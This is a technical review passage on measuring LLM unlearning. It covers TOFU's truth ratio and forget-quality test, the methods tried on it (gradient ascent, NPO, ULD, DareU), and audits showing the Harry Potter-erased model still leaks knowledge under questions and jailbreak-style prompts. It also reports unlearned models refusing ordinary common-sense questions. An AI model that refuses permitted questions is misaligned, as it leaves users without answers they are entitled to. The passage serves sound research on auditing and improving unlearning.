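To measure forgetting, TOFU compares how probable the model finds true and false answers to the same question. GPT-4 wrote a paraphrase of each true answer and five false answers in a similar form. For Carmen Montenegro, the paraphrase is "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction", and one of the false answers has "Romance" instead. The truth ratio is

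*R* = [ (1/5) · Σ *P*(*â* | *q*)^(1/|*â*|) ] / *P*(*ã* | *q*)^(1/|*ã*|)

Here *q* is the question, *ã* is the true paraphrase and *â* is each of the five false answers in turn. *P* is the probability the model assigns to the whole answer, and vertical bars around an answer mean its length in tokens. Raising *P* to the power of one over that length gives an average probability per token, so long answers don't score lower just because they are long.

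If a model assigns a probability of 0.4 to the true paraphrase and an average of 0.1 to the false answers, the truth ratio is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. If unlearning lowers all of these probabilities to 0.02, the ratio rises to 1. But if it divides each of them by ten, to 0.04 and 0.01, the ratio stays at 0.25. The model is then much less likely to produce the true answer, but that answer is still four times as likely as the average false one. The truth ratio can therefore detect knowledge that no longer appears in the model's normal answers.

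TOFU uses the paraphrase because fine-tuning makes the exact wording of the training answer especially probable. Comparing that wording with false answers would partly measure memory of the sentence rather than of the fact.

Later papers use the name "truth ratio" for different formulas, so ratios from two papers are comparable only if both use the same one. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) doesn't average the false answers' probabilities but multiplies them and takes the fifth root. If one false answer has a probability of 0.3 and the other four have 0.05 each, the average is still 0.1, but this version gives a ratio of 0.18. Dorna and colleagues divide the true answer's probability by the sum of the true and false ones, so the same model would score 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8, and a higher number means more knowledge.

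### Forget quality

A single truth ratio is hard to interpret because a model never trained on text about Carmen Montenegro might still assign a higher probability to historical fiction than to romance for someone with her name, or the reverse. Maini and colleagues therefore compute the ratios for all the questions in the forget set with both the unlearned model and the retain model, and compare the two distributions using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.

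For each value *x*, the test compares the share of ratios in each collection that are at most *x*. The test statistic *D* is the largest gap between the two shares at any *x*. For example, if 70% of the unlearned model's ratios are at most 0.6 but only 50% of the retain model's are, the gap at 0.6 is 0.2. Forget quality is the test's p-value, which is roughly the probability of a gap at least as large as *D* if both collections came from the same distribution. A high value means the test found no clear difference between the models, and Maini and colleagues use 0.05 as the threshold.

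They preferred this test to a t-test or a Wilcoxon test because those mainly compare averages or medians and could miss other differences between the distributions. They also considered the approach of a 2023 unlearning competition, which involved training and unlearning more than 500 copies of a model, but this required too much computation for language models.

The test gives the expected results in the most basic comparisons. When the researchers compared retain models trained for different splits, using forget-set authors that neither model had been trained on, the p-values were between 0.77 and 0.99. The TOFU checkpoint, which was trained on every author, had a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁹ on the 10% split.

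### Why scores from different splits are not comparable

The p-value depends on the number of questions as well as on the gap. From the formula in the TOFU paper's appendix, it is approximately

*p* ≈ 2 · exp(−2*D*² · *nm* / (*n* + *m*))

where *n* and *m* are the numbers of truth ratios from the two models. Both models answer the same questions, so *n* = *m* and the formula shortens to 2 · exp(−*nD*²), as *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) also gives it. The exact calculation uses an infinite series, which *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (2025) sets out, but its later terms hardly matter at these gaps.

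| Authors to forget | Questions per model | p-value for a gap of 0.2 | Gap at which p reaches 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 200 | 0.0007 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 400 | 0.0000002 | 0.10 |

A gap of 0.2 passes the test easily with 40 questions and fails by a wide margin with 400. The model may have forgotten just as much in the second case, but the test has ten times as much data for detecting the same difference.

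Maini and colleagues' figures for the TOFU checkpoint before any unlearning show this effect. Its p-value is 0.0005 on the 1% split, 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ on the 5% split and 10⁻¹⁹ on the 10% split, and the gaps that produce these values are about 0.45, 0.41 and 0.33. By p-value, the checkpoint looks furthest from the retain model on the 10% split, where the gap is smallest.

The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compares forget quality across the three splits and describes larger forget sets as generally more challenging. This may well be true, but forget quality can't establish it, because the p-value would fall with more questions even if the gap stayed the same. Reporting *D* next to the p-value would solve most of this problem without extra computation.

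### Why a high score does not prove removal

A statistical test of this kind can give evidence that two distributions differ, but not that they are the same, however high the p-value. *DP2Unlearning* (2025) nevertheless takes any p-value of at least 0.05 to indicate "good forgetting". It justifies the threshold by citing TOFU's 4,000 questions, although the forget set contains only 40 to 400 of them.

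Treating p-values as amounts of forgetting is also a mistake. *Distribution Preference Optimization* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a forget quality of 0.86 on the 10% split for its method and 0.45 for the closest competitor, and describes the first as nearly double the second. With 400 questions, those values correspond to gaps of about 0.04 and 0.06. Both p-values are above the threshold, so neither method differs detectably from the retain model, and the scores give no good reason to rank one method above the other.

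The clearest counterexample is a method that removes nothing from the model. In *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026) leave the weights alone and use software that alters the model's internal activations when a question resembles the forget set. They acknowledge that the forgotten content stays in the weights, and anyone who has those weights can run the model without the software. Yet on a small Llama 3.2 model, the method got a forget quality of 0.77 on the 1% split, far above the threshold. On the 5% split it got only 0.0014. The implied gaps are about 0.15 and 0.19, so most of this 550-fold drop comes from the larger number of questions.

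The score also depends on which answers the test uses. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) applied gradient ascent to a Llama 3.1 8B model on the 1% split. Forget quality, which they report as a base-10 logarithm where 0 is best, improved from −20.73 to −5.03. In the examples they print, the model still repeated its training answers word for word, including the one about the florist and the game developer. When they used the original answers instead of the paraphrases, the score fell to −31.05.

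This shows that an improving score can mislead, but the failed erasure still didn't pass the test, since −5.03 means a p-value of about 0.00001. The figures are also puzzling, because with 40 questions per model, even completely separate distributions give a p-value of about 10⁻²³, so the standard test on that split can't produce −31.05.

Maini and colleagues had already warned that a model that writes gibberish might also score well. It may give similarly low probabilities to true and false answers, which could make its truth ratios resemble those of a retain model. They rely on model utility to detect such cases. But a model with random weights scored badly in their test, with a p-value of 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ on the 10% split, about as bad as the TOFU checkpoint's. Presumably its truth ratios were all close to 1, while a retain model's are more spread out.

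### Why a low score does not prove that knowledge survived

Maini and colleagues also tested Llama 2 before any fine-tuning on TOFU. It had never seen any of the invented authors, so they expected high p-values on the forget sets. The results were 0.1650 on the 1% split, 0.0297 on the 5% split and 0.0031 on the 10% split. They treat the two models as indistinguishable, but by their own threshold of 0.05, Llama 2 fails the test on the 5% and 10% splits even though it had nothing to forget.

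This is probably because the retain model was trained on at least 180 other invented authors. It has learned how TOFU's answers usually sound and what its authors tend to be like, which affects the probabilities it gives to answers about authors it wasn't trained on. The unaltered Llama 2 had no such training. A low forget quality can therefore reflect a difference in style or in general assumptions about the authors, so showing that a particular fact survived requires more direct evidence.

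### What TOFU leaves out

Maini and colleagues list several omissions, some deliberate. TOFU covers only knowledge from fine-tuning, because including knowledge from pretraining would have made it impossible to control what the model was trained on. A fact learned from 20 question-and-answer pairs shortly before unlearning may be stored differently in the weights from one learned from thousands of web pages. Success on TOFU would therefore not show that the same method could erase knowledge of Harry Potter.

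TOFU tests whether a method can make a model forget everything about a person. It does not test whether a method can remove one fact, such as a home address, and leave the rest of the biography intact, or whether it can remove an unwanted behaviour.

In practice, a company would first have to find the data to erase and suitable data to preserve, whereas TOFU supplies the exact data for both. The researchers considered this fair for a first benchmark because the methods they tried did poorly even with that help. They suggested that a later version might withhold the original retain set.

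TOFU also excludes instructions in the prompt, on the grounds that they give no real privacy. It requires the computing work to grow no faster than the forget set, so that a company that receives a request about one person does not have to process its whole training set again. TOFU acknowledges that this exact rule might not be the best one.

### Revisions since 2025

OpenUnlearning, a software toolkit that Dorna and colleagues released in March 2025, includes the most thorough test of TOFU's measures so far. The team trained 30 small Llama 3.2 models on the 20 invented authors in the 10% forget set, in varied formats, and another 30 on similar material without those authors. They checked how well each of 12 measures separated the two groups. A score of 1 means every model with the knowledge ranked above every model without it, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Their version of the truth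 ratio scored highest, at 0.95, while ROUGE scored 0.79.

The truth ratio did much worse, scoring 0.43 out of 1, on a test that retrained unlearned models on the forgotten material. It often indicated successful forgetting in models that then recovered the facts faster than a retain model learned them. The best measure overall was extraction strength, which is based on how much of an answer someone must supply before the model completes the rest exactly. These results concern the truth ratio as a measure of one model's knowledge and do not validate the p-value, which Dorna and colleagues classify separately as a measure of privacy.

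OpenUnlearning also paraphrases the benchmark's questions, because TOFU tests models on the same questions they trained on, which can inflate scores. Because users had complained of poor quality and tokenization problems in the original Llama 2 and Phi-1.5 checkpoints, the team published replacements based on Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights. Many recent results on TOFU therefore provide little direct evidence about Llama 2.

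Cho and colleagues propose replacing forget quality with a measure called FADE. It samples 100 answers to each question from the unlearned model and 100 from the retain model, then compares the probabilities the two models assign to them. The score is close to zero only if the two models would give a similar range of answers. By this measure, many unlearned models were further from the retain model than the original checkpoint was, even when their forget quality had improved. FADE does not depend on a fixed set of paraphrases, and it should penalize gibberish. But a good score would not prove that knowledge was removed, since Lee and colleagues' bilingual model matched its control's outputs while keeping traces of Korean.

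*K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, rightly objects that TOFU examines only direct answers to questions, so information could remain recoverable in other ways. Its claim that a model can get a high forget quality by refusing to answer is more doubtful, because the truth ratio uses the probabilities of prepared answers, not the text the model writes. When Turani and colleagues added an instruction to refuse, forget quality was only 0.003 on the 1% split. But their ROUGE-L score of 0.80 suggests that the model often answered anyway, so this was a weak test of refusal.

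TOFU remains one of the most widely used unlearning benchmarks, but researchers increasingly score it in other ways. *KUDA* (2026) adds measures of whether answers keep their meaning and are factually correct. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) skips the 1% split as too easy and scores forgetting by the harmonic mean of four of OpenUnlearning's more reliable metrics.

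## The training objectives tried on TOFU

Maini and colleagues tested four simple unlearning methods on TOFU and concluded that all four were weak. The methods all fine-tune the TOFU checkpoint and differ only in the loss they minimize. In the table, *L*(*F*) and *L*(*R*) are the average losses on the answers in the forget set and the retain set, respectively. *F*ᵢdk is the forget set with every answer replaced by a phrase such as "I'm not sure".

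| Method | Loss to reduce | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | −*L*(*F*) | make the forgotten answers unlikely |
| Gradient difference | −*L*(*F*) + *L*(*R*) | also keep training on the other authors |
| KL minimization | −*L*(*F*) + KL(original ‖ current) on *R* | also keep predictions about the other authors unchanged |
| "I don't know" training | *L*(*F*ᵢdk) + *L*(*R*) | teach a refusal and keep the other authors |

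### How each method goes wrong

Gradient ascent starts slowly, as Eldan and Russinovich pointed out, because the gradient on a token's logit has size 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives that token. The gradient grows as *p* falls, reaching 0.99 when *p* is 0.01, so training pushes hardest on text the model is already unlikely to produce. Training also has no natural stopping point, because −log *p* has no upper limit.

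In *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs*, Cha, Cho and colleagues (2024) point out that gradient ascent has another weakness. It raises the logits of all the other tokens in the vocabulary without singling out a replacement. Their loss for each token is 1 + *p*(correct token) − *p*(most likely other token), which can't fall below 0 and mostly affects those two tokens.

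Gradient difference adds ordinary training on retained authors. To keep computation proportional to the size of the forget set, Maini and colleagues drew one retained question for each forgotten one, so on the 1% split the model was trained on only 40 of the 3,960 retained questions in each pass. The two terms also conflict. With Llama 2, utility first dropped sharply while forget quality improved, and then utility recovered while forget quality worsened. "I don't know" training followed a similar pattern.

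KL minimization adds a term that penalizes any change in the model's next-token probabilities on retained text. The change is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which shows how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. The term protects only what the retained text covers. In an example from *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a model has to forget Isaac Newton, and the retained text covers Aristotle but not the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. After five passes, the model no longer said where Newton was born and still answered correctly about Aristotle, but it had also stopped answering about Hinton. After ten passes, its answers about all three men broke down into repetitions of "Christmas", the day of Newton's birth.

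"I don't know" training has no reversed loss that could grow without limit. Maini and colleagues call it preference optimization, although it uses the ordinary training loss. They also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour one answer over another, but found it unstable. The usual problem with both methods is that the model refuses too often. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that models trained in these ways also answered "I don't know" to common-sense questions.

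### The first results on Llama 2

Maini and colleagues ran each method for five passes over the forget set. On the 1% split, Llama 2's utility looked stable, but forget quality never rose above 0.01, well short of the 0.05 threshold. Five passes over 40 questions, at 32 questions per step, come to only about six updates, so some of these models may have had too little training, though ten passes did not help Phi-1.5.

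On the larger splits, some models reached a high forget quality but lost much of their utility. Some models began to write gibberish after only two passes, even with methods that used retained data. After two passes of KL minimization, a Llama 2 model produced "a successful Marais Marauders series behind running running running" when asked about the future plans of an invented author called Raven Marais.

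### How the damage spread

Maini and colleagues tracked ROUGE-L scores while applying gradient difference to Llama 2 on the 5% split. Scores on the retained invented authors fell sharply along with those on the forgotten ones, even though gradient difference was training on the retained authors at the same time. Scores on real authors also fell but stayed higher, and scores on world facts hardly changed.

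The researchers call this knowledge entanglement. The model learned about all 200 authors in one round of fine-tuning, from similarly formatted questions, so it probably uses many of the same weights to answer questions about any of them. Lowering the probability of one author's biography then also lowers the probability of the others'.

This ordering comes from one combination of method and split. In other runs, all the scores collapsed together as the model's output became gibberish. ROUGE-L also exaggerates the contrast, because the TOFU checkpoint could recite its answers about invented authors almost word for word. It can lose much of that wording while retaining the facts. The general pattern is plausible, but the size of the differences is uncertain.

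### NPO

Zhang and colleagues thought that gradient ascent failed mainly because it drives the model away from its starting point too fast. In April 2024, they proposed negative preference optimization (NPO), whose push weakens as the forgotten text becomes unlikely. They derived it from DPO, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. NPO treats the answer to be forgotten as the rejected one and has no preferred answer. Its loss is

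*L*_NPO = (2/β) · average of log[ 1 + ( *P*_now(*a* | *q*) / *P*_start(*a* | *q*) )^β ]

Here *P*_now is the probability that the current model gives to the whole answer *a* to question *q*, *P*_start is the probability that the TOFU checkpoint gave it, and β is a positive constant. As *P*_now approaches zero, so does the loss, and it can't go any lower. The gradient for each answer points in the same direction as in gradient ascent but is multiplied by a weight:

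*W* = 2 · *P*_now^β / ( *P*_now^β + *P*_start^β )

At the start, the two probabilities are equal and *W* is 1, so NPO begins exactly like gradient ascent. If β is 0.1 and the natural logarithm of the answer's probability has fallen by 50, the ratio *P*_now / *P*_start, raised to the power β, is exp(−0.1 × 50) = exp(−5), or about 0.0067. The weight is then 2 × 0.0067 / 1.0067, or about 0.013, so the gradient for this answer is about 75 times smaller than under gradient ascent.

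| Fall in log-probability | Weight with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.54 |
| 20 | 0.24 |
| 50 | 0.013 |
| 100 | 0.00009 |

A fall of 50 in log-probability is spread over the whole answer, so each token in a 50-token answer becomes about 2.7 times less likely on average. If the model was almost certain of every token before, the average probability per token is now roughly 0.37. NPO's updates therefore shrink long before the model's output has to turn into gibberish. NPO also weights each answer separately, so training concentrates on the answers that the model still gives a high probability.

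The constant β sets how soon this happens. As β approaches zero, the weight stays near 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues also proved that NPO moves away from the starting point more slowly than gradient ascent in logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model. If the examples to forget have little in common, the distance grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. The proof does not cover language models, but their experiments showed a similar contrast.

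They tested NPO on Llama-2-7b-chat with ten passes over the forget set, averaged over five runs:

- **1% split:** all three versions of NPO reached nearly perfect forget quality. Some older methods also passed 0.05.
- **5% split:** only the versions of NPO passed 0.05.
- **10% split:** only NPO with an added retain loss, *L*(*R*), passed 0.05 while keeping most of the model's utility.
- **20% and 30% of the authors:** NPO with the retain loss was the only method to pass.
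- **50% and 90%:** with equal weights on the two losses, forget quality for half the authors was only about 0.001. After the researchers multiplied the retain loss by 5 for the 50% task and by 12 for the 90% task, forget quality passed 0.05 and utility stayed above 0.55 in both.

The results for forgetting more than 10% of the authors are less thorough than they look. Zhang and colleagues computed forget quality on only the usual 20 authors, even when the model had to forget 180, because the test needs paraphrases and false answers, which TOFU supplied only for its standard sets.

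On the 10% split, increasing the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 2 improved forget quality as well as utility, but a further increase to 5 reduced forget quality. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retain loss preserves the usual form of TOFU's answers while NPO removes the specific facts, so the model gives well-formed wrong answers, as a retain model does. This explanation fits the low forget quality of the unaltered Llama 2, which had not learned TOFU's style. A high forget quality score therefore depends partly on answering in that style.

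### ULD and the logit difference

In June 2024, Ji and colleagues published a method called Unlearning from Logit Difference (ULD), which avoids a reversed loss altogether. It trains a second, smaller model, the assistant, to remember the forget set and to know nothing about the retain set. It then subtracts the assistant's logits from the original model's:

*l*_unlearned = *l*_original − α · *l*_assistant

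The constant α sets the strength of the subtraction. When a question is about an author to be forgotten, both models give the true answer a high probability, and the subtraction lowers it. On other questions, the assistant should give every token about the same logit, and subtracting the same number from every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Eldan and Russinovich had also subtracted logits, but only to make labels for fine-tuning. ULD repeats the subtraction for every token it generates, so the assistant has to run alongside the original model.

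The assistant model consists of the first 8 of Llama 2's 32 layers and its output layer, plus about 20 million trainable weights. Learning about 20 authors is far easier than preserving the rest of Llama 2's knowledge, and training took less than a third as long as with NPO.

Ji and colleagues compared ULD with the other methods on the 7B chat model. Each pair of numbers gives forget quality, then model utility.

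| Method | 1% split | 5% split | 10% split |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU checkpoint | 0.001 / 0.62 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ / 0.62 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ / 0.62 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.40 / 0.52 | 0.05 / 0.37 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ / 0 |
| Gradient difference | 0.27 / 0.53 | 0.11 / 0.33 | 0.009 / 0.17 |
| KL minimization | 0.40 / 0.53 | 0.14 / 0.35 | 0.0002 / 0.05 |
| DPO with "I don't know" | 0.27 / 0.58 | 0.0001 / 0.02 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ / 0 |
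| NPO | 0.66 / 0.52 | 0.68 / 0.19 | 0.09 / 0.26 |
| NPO with retain loss | 0.58 / 0.57 | 0.46 / 0.44 | 0.29 / 0.53 |
| ULD | 0.99 / 0.62 | 0.73 / 0.62 | 0.48 / 0.62 |

ULD had the best forget quality on every split and no measured loss of utility. Its forget quality is lower on the larger forget sets because the same gap from the retain model gives a lower p-value when there are more questions. If Ji and colleagues scored every question in each forget set, the three p-values correspond to gaps of about 0.10, 0.07 and 0.06, so ULD came slightly closer to the retain model on the larger splits.

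ULD did some damage even though utility was unchanged. On the 10% split, the ROUGE-L score for retained authors fell from 0.98 to 0.86. ULD also depends heavily on extra training data made from the forget set, including paraphrases of its answers and versions with wrong facts. Without this data, forget quality on the 10% split was about 10⁻⁷. The same data did not help the older methods, so ULD's advantage does not come from the data alone.

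ULD only suppresses the knowledge, because it leaves Llama 2's weights unchanged. It uses an assistant, a second model trained to memorize the material meant to be erased.

### Choosing when to stop

The older methods scored much higher here than in the original TOFU experiments. Gradient ascent reached a forget quality of 0.40 on the 1% split, where Maini and colleagues never saw more than 0.01. One difference is that Ji and colleagues trained for ten passes and reported the pass with the best forget quality. Zhang and colleagues also plotted each method at its best point. Scores vary with the random seed too, which Ji and colleagues give as the reason for their lower NPO scores on the 1% split.

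Reporting the best of ten noisy scores inflates every method's result, especially for unstable methods such as gradient ascent, which may do well briefly and then collapse. On the 1% split, Zhang and colleagues found that it peaked at the sixth update and then declined drastically. A company could not choose its stopping point this way, because computing forget quality requires a retain model, and a company that already had one would not need to unlearn anything.

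*Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning* (2026) also tests Llama 2 7B on all three splits, but it selects checkpoints more strictly. It considers only those that keep at least 95% of the original model's utility, and reports the best forgetting result among them. This excludes badly damaged models, though the final choice still depends on the test score.

### DareU

In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) question whether unlearning should aim to make the forgotten answers unlikely. They asked Llama 2 models which book by the invented author Edward Patrick Sullivan shows the influence of his father, a radiologist. The TOFU checkpoint named the correct book. A retrained model, which had never seen Sullivan's biography, made up a title, *The X-Ray of Shadows*. A collapsed model repeated the word "keen". The original model gave this gibberish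 the lowest likelihood of the three answers, so an objective that only rewards unlikely text would score it above the retrained model's fluent guess.

Lu and colleagues' method, DareU, first trains a small classifier to predict whose data an answer came from. The classifier was correct about 88% of the time. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for answering questions about the forgotten authors in ways that the classifier does not trace back to the forgotten data. In the Sullivan example, the classifier scored the correct answer 0.9998, the gibberish 0.28 and the made-up title 0.006. A separate term keeps the model's predictions on retained questions close to the original ones.

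The table gives the results for Llama-2-7b-chat on the 10% split. The best value in each column is the one closest to the retrained model's. The Tug-of-War score combines the differences in ROUGE-L between a model and the retrained model on the forget set, the retain set and a test set. It equals 1 when all three differences are zero.

| Model | ROUGE-L, forgotten | ROUGE-L, retained | Tug-of-War | Truth ratio |
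|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.908 | 0.901 | 0.455 | 0.508 |
| Retrained | 0.381 | 0.917 | 1.000 | 0.669 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.739 |
| Gradient difference | 0.419 | 0.601 | 0.614 | 0.541 |
| "I don't know" training | 0.028 | 0.804 | 0.548 | 0.530 |
| NPO | 0.286 | 0.318 | 0.239 | 0.596 |
| DareU | 0.407 | 0.797 | 0.816 | 0.564 |

Overall, DareU's written answers came closest to the retrained model's. DareU took about eight minutes, compared with 31 seconds for gradient ascent and 20 minutes for retraining. Lu and colleagues do not report TOFU's forget quality, so these figures don't allow a direct comparison between DareU and ULD.

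The truth ratios are less encouraging. The average was 0.508 before unlearning and 0.669 for a model retrained without the authors to be forgotten. DareU closed about a third of that gap and NPO a little over half, but NPO did far more damage to knowledge of the retained authors. The DareU model still favoured true answers over false ones more than the retrained model did, even when it no longer wrote the true answers. This suggests that some knowledge was suppressed rather than removed, though an average can't show which facts survived.

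Training the model to answer "I don't know" barely changed the truth ratio. The model's ROUGE-L score on forgotten authors was far below the retrained model's, because a refusal shares few words with the reference answer. Lu and colleagues add that refusals also create a privacy problem, because they reveal whose data the developer has tried to erase.

### High scores with the original weights intact

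Cong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*, express the objection to refusals mathematically. Suppose a model that had never read Carmen Montenegro's biography would give a probability of 0.3 to some set of guesses about her genre, and unlearning forces that probability down to 0.05. The unlearned model's distribution must then differ from the retain model's by at least 0.25. Unlearning has to suppress paraphrases of the true answer without removing guesses that a retain model would make.

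EASE extends ULD with a second assistant. The first assistant learns the forget set and the retained questions most similar to it, and EASE subtracts its logits from the model's. The second learns only those similar retained questions, and EASE adds its logits back. EASE got the best combined score in five of six main TOFU settings, and it leaked 22% less than ULD on questions where forgotten and retained material overlap. Like ULD, however, it corrects only the model's output, and the weights still contain the forgotten material.

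In *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) also leave the weights unchanged. They insert small trainable matrices after selected layers and restrict them to changes that should hardly affect retained text. They note that removing the matrices restores the original computation.

A high forget quality therefore means only that a model, with any added parts, ranks prepared true and false answers much as a retain model does. To find out whether the facts are still in the weights, researchers have to question the model in other ways, examine its internal activations or try to retrain it.

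## What questions and prompts drew out of the erased models

Eldan and Russinovich had invited others to recover Harry Potter from the WHP model, and the first audit appeared within the month, in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* by Weijia Shi and colleagues. The paper is mainly about how to tell whether a model trained on a given text when its developer won't disclose the training data. Shi and colleagues adapted their method to look for parts of the novels that the erasure had missed.

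### The Min-K% audit

Their method, Min-K% Prob, starts from the idea that almost any text contains a few surprising words. A model that has trained on the text should find even those words less surprising. The method therefore ignores the easy tokens and averages the log-probabilities of the hardest ones:

Min-K% Prob = (1/*E*) · Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁)

The sum covers only the *k*% of tokens to which the model assigned the lowest probabilities, and *E* is the number of those tokens. Shi and colleagues set *k* to 20. For a ten-token sentence, the sum therefore covers two tokens, and if their log-probabilities are −7 and −5, the score is −6.

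The method is only moderately accurate at detecting training data. In tests on five older models, a Wikipedia article written before the model was trained scored higher than one written afterward about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. To test the WHP model, the researchers instead scored the same passage with both that model and the original Llama 2 chat model, then divided one score by the other. They flagged the passage if the ratio was between 1/1.15 and 1.15, which meant the erasure had hardly changed the model's predictions for the hardest tokens. In the example above, a WHP score of −6.5 would give a ratio of 1.08 and a flag, while a score of −9 would give 1.5 and no flag.

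They cut the first four novels into about 1,000 chunks of 512 words, and the test flagged 188 of them. A similar comparison using perplexity, which depends on all the tokens in a passage, flagged none.

A chunk could be flagged even if the WHP model does not remember it. If the original Llama 2 never learned the chunk well, the erasure had little to change, and the two scores would match anyway. The researchers therefore gave the WHP model the first 200 words of each flagged chunk, sampled 20 continuations, and had GPT-4 rate their similarity to the real story from 1 to 5. They report that 5.3% of the completions scored at least 4, but also that 10 chunks did. Since 10 is 5.3% of the 188 flagged chunks, the percentage probably refers to chunks and not to the 3,760 continuations. In that case, the model closely followed the story in about 1% of all the chunks tested.

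This is weak evidence that the plot survived. A two-hundred-word opening introduces the characters and sets up a scene, so a model that had never been trained on the books would sometimes continue it in a similar way. Shi and colleagues report no results on the same openings for such a model or for the original Llama 2.

The researchers' questions were more revealing. GPT-4 wrote 1,000 questions about the series, and the ratio test flagged 103 of them. The researchers sampled 20 answers to each question from the WHP model and compared them with GPT-4's own answers. ROUGE-L recall averaged 0.23 on the flagged questions and 0.10 on the rest, so the test picked out questions on which the WHP model gave more of the expected answer. These averages don't show how many answers were right, but some individual answers are hard to explain as guesses. The model named Aragog as Hagrid's giant spider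 friend, and it said correctly that the "Accio" spell summons objects and that "Crucio" causes unbearable pain. Other answers on the researchers' list are much weaker evidence, such as that a dragon guards treasure, which is true in much fantasy.

In several answers, the model got a detail right but attributed it to the wrong books. It said that a dragon guards the vaults at Gringotts Bank in "the Harry Roper series by T.L. Knighton", and that "Alohomora" unlocks doors in the "Magic for Good" series by John G. Hartness. Eldan and Russinovich found a similar leak, which mentioned a "Harry Hex" series. The erasure seems to have broken the link between a spell and the title of the series, but not between the spell and its effect.

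### Shostack's ten prompts

In March 2024, the security specialist Adam Shostack reported a much smaller trial in *The Boy Who Survived* (Shostack, 2024). He ran the WHP model on a 2019 iMac with Ollama, a program for using language models on a personal computer. He had to convert the model to another file format, and he left all settings at their defaults. He gave it ten prompts and counted two explicit mentions of Harry Potter and two near misses.

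In one explicit mention, the model correctly defined "muggle" as a non-magical person in the Harry Potter books, but named Terry Pratchett as their author. In the other, it identified "He Who Shall Not Be Named" as the villain of a Harry Potter series by Michael Scott. The two near misses were a reference to "the harry harris series by jasper fforde" and a video game character called Voldemar Grunther.

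Shostack asked fewer than ten different questions. He asked about muggles twice in the same words and got an almost correct answer the first time and the correct definition the second. He also asked twice about a boy who survived an attack by an evil wizard. The model first produced no text, then a story about a boy named Jack on a camping trip. Three prompts about "mudblood" produced no clear reference to the books, although Eldan and Russinovich had seen their model supply that word. In *Eternal sunshine of the spotless LLM*, a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, he credits the model for these failures and says it did well on his first attempts.

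The clearest leak came later and is not part of the count. When asked why a British man named Harry Potter might find his name a nuisance, the model mentioned J.K. Rowling and "The Boy Who Lived", neither of which appeared in the prompt.

Ten prompts can't establish how often the model reveals Harry Potter knowledge, and Shostack did not run the original Llama 2 for comparison. The conversion and the default settings may have affected the answers, but they are very unlikely to have given the model its knowledge of what a muggle is. The trial therefore contradicts Eldan and Russinovich's claim to "effectively erase the model's ability to generate or recall Harry Potter-related content". The repeated question about muggles also shows why a single answer is a poor test. The software picks tokens partly at random, so a fact missing from one answer may appear in the next.

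### Familiarity fell, but trivia scores did not

In February 2024, Lynch and colleagues made the broadest early study of the WHP model. They fine-tuned it and trained probes on its activations. They also tested it with several kinds of text, each time comparing it with the original Llama 2 chat model.

Several of the tests used the familiarity score. Each model wrote 20 tokens in response to a prompt, always choosing the most likely next token, and GPT-4 graded the result. In the first test, the researchers had GPT-4 translate the prompts into Spanish and Russian, because fine-tuning in one language does not always affect behaviour in another. Both models scored far lower than in English, and the WHP model still scored below Llama 2. The erasure seems to have carried over to the other languages, but Llama 2 did so poorly in them that there was little knowledge to compare.

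Next, the researchers put either the opening lines of the first novel or a summary of the series before the prompts. The WHP model's familiarity rose, both in absolute terms and relative to Llama 2's. The researchers had tried to keep the answers out of the summaries, but even the short one includes the names Ron, Hermione, Hogwarts and Voldemort. Some of the rise may therefore come from copying names in the context, and some from knowledge that the context helped to bring out. A model not trained on the books would have been a useful control, because it could only copy. Jailbreak-style prompts also raised the score modestly.

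The WHP model remained less familiar with Harry Potter than Llama 2 in all these tests, which supports Eldan and Russinovich's result. They had made the model much less likely to produce unrequested details from Rowling's world, and the change persisted with prompts they had not trained it on.

Trivia questions gave a very different result. Lynch and colleagues used GPT-4 to make 1,239 questions about the series and asked them in three ways:

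- **Short answer:** the model writes a sentence, and GPT-4 judges whether it is correct.
- **Easy choice:** the model picks between the right answer and an implausible one. Harry's owl is either Hedwig or Garfield.
- **Hard choice:** both options come from the books. The owl is either Hedwig or Errol, which is another owl in the series.

The WHP model did slightly better than the original Llama 2 on short-answer questions and only slightly worse on choice questions.

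The researchers think the choice format helped because the model only has to write "A" or "B", and neither letter is part of the Rowling vocabulary that the erasure had trained it to avoid. This can't explain the short answers, where the model has to produce the name Hedwig itself. The likelier reason there is that a direct question looks nothing like the text used for the erasure, which may also explain the earlier "Hogwarts" leak.

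The short answers are also the strongest evidence in the study that knowledge survived. Someone who hasn't read the books can reject Garfield as the name of Harry's owl, but is unlikely to guess "Hedwig" without options. If the erasure had removed such facts from the weights, the WHP model should have scored well below its parent. GPT-4 may have graded leniently, since it received both the correct answer and an instruction to use its own knowledge. But it graded both models in the same way, and leniency alone is unlikely to have hidden a large gap.

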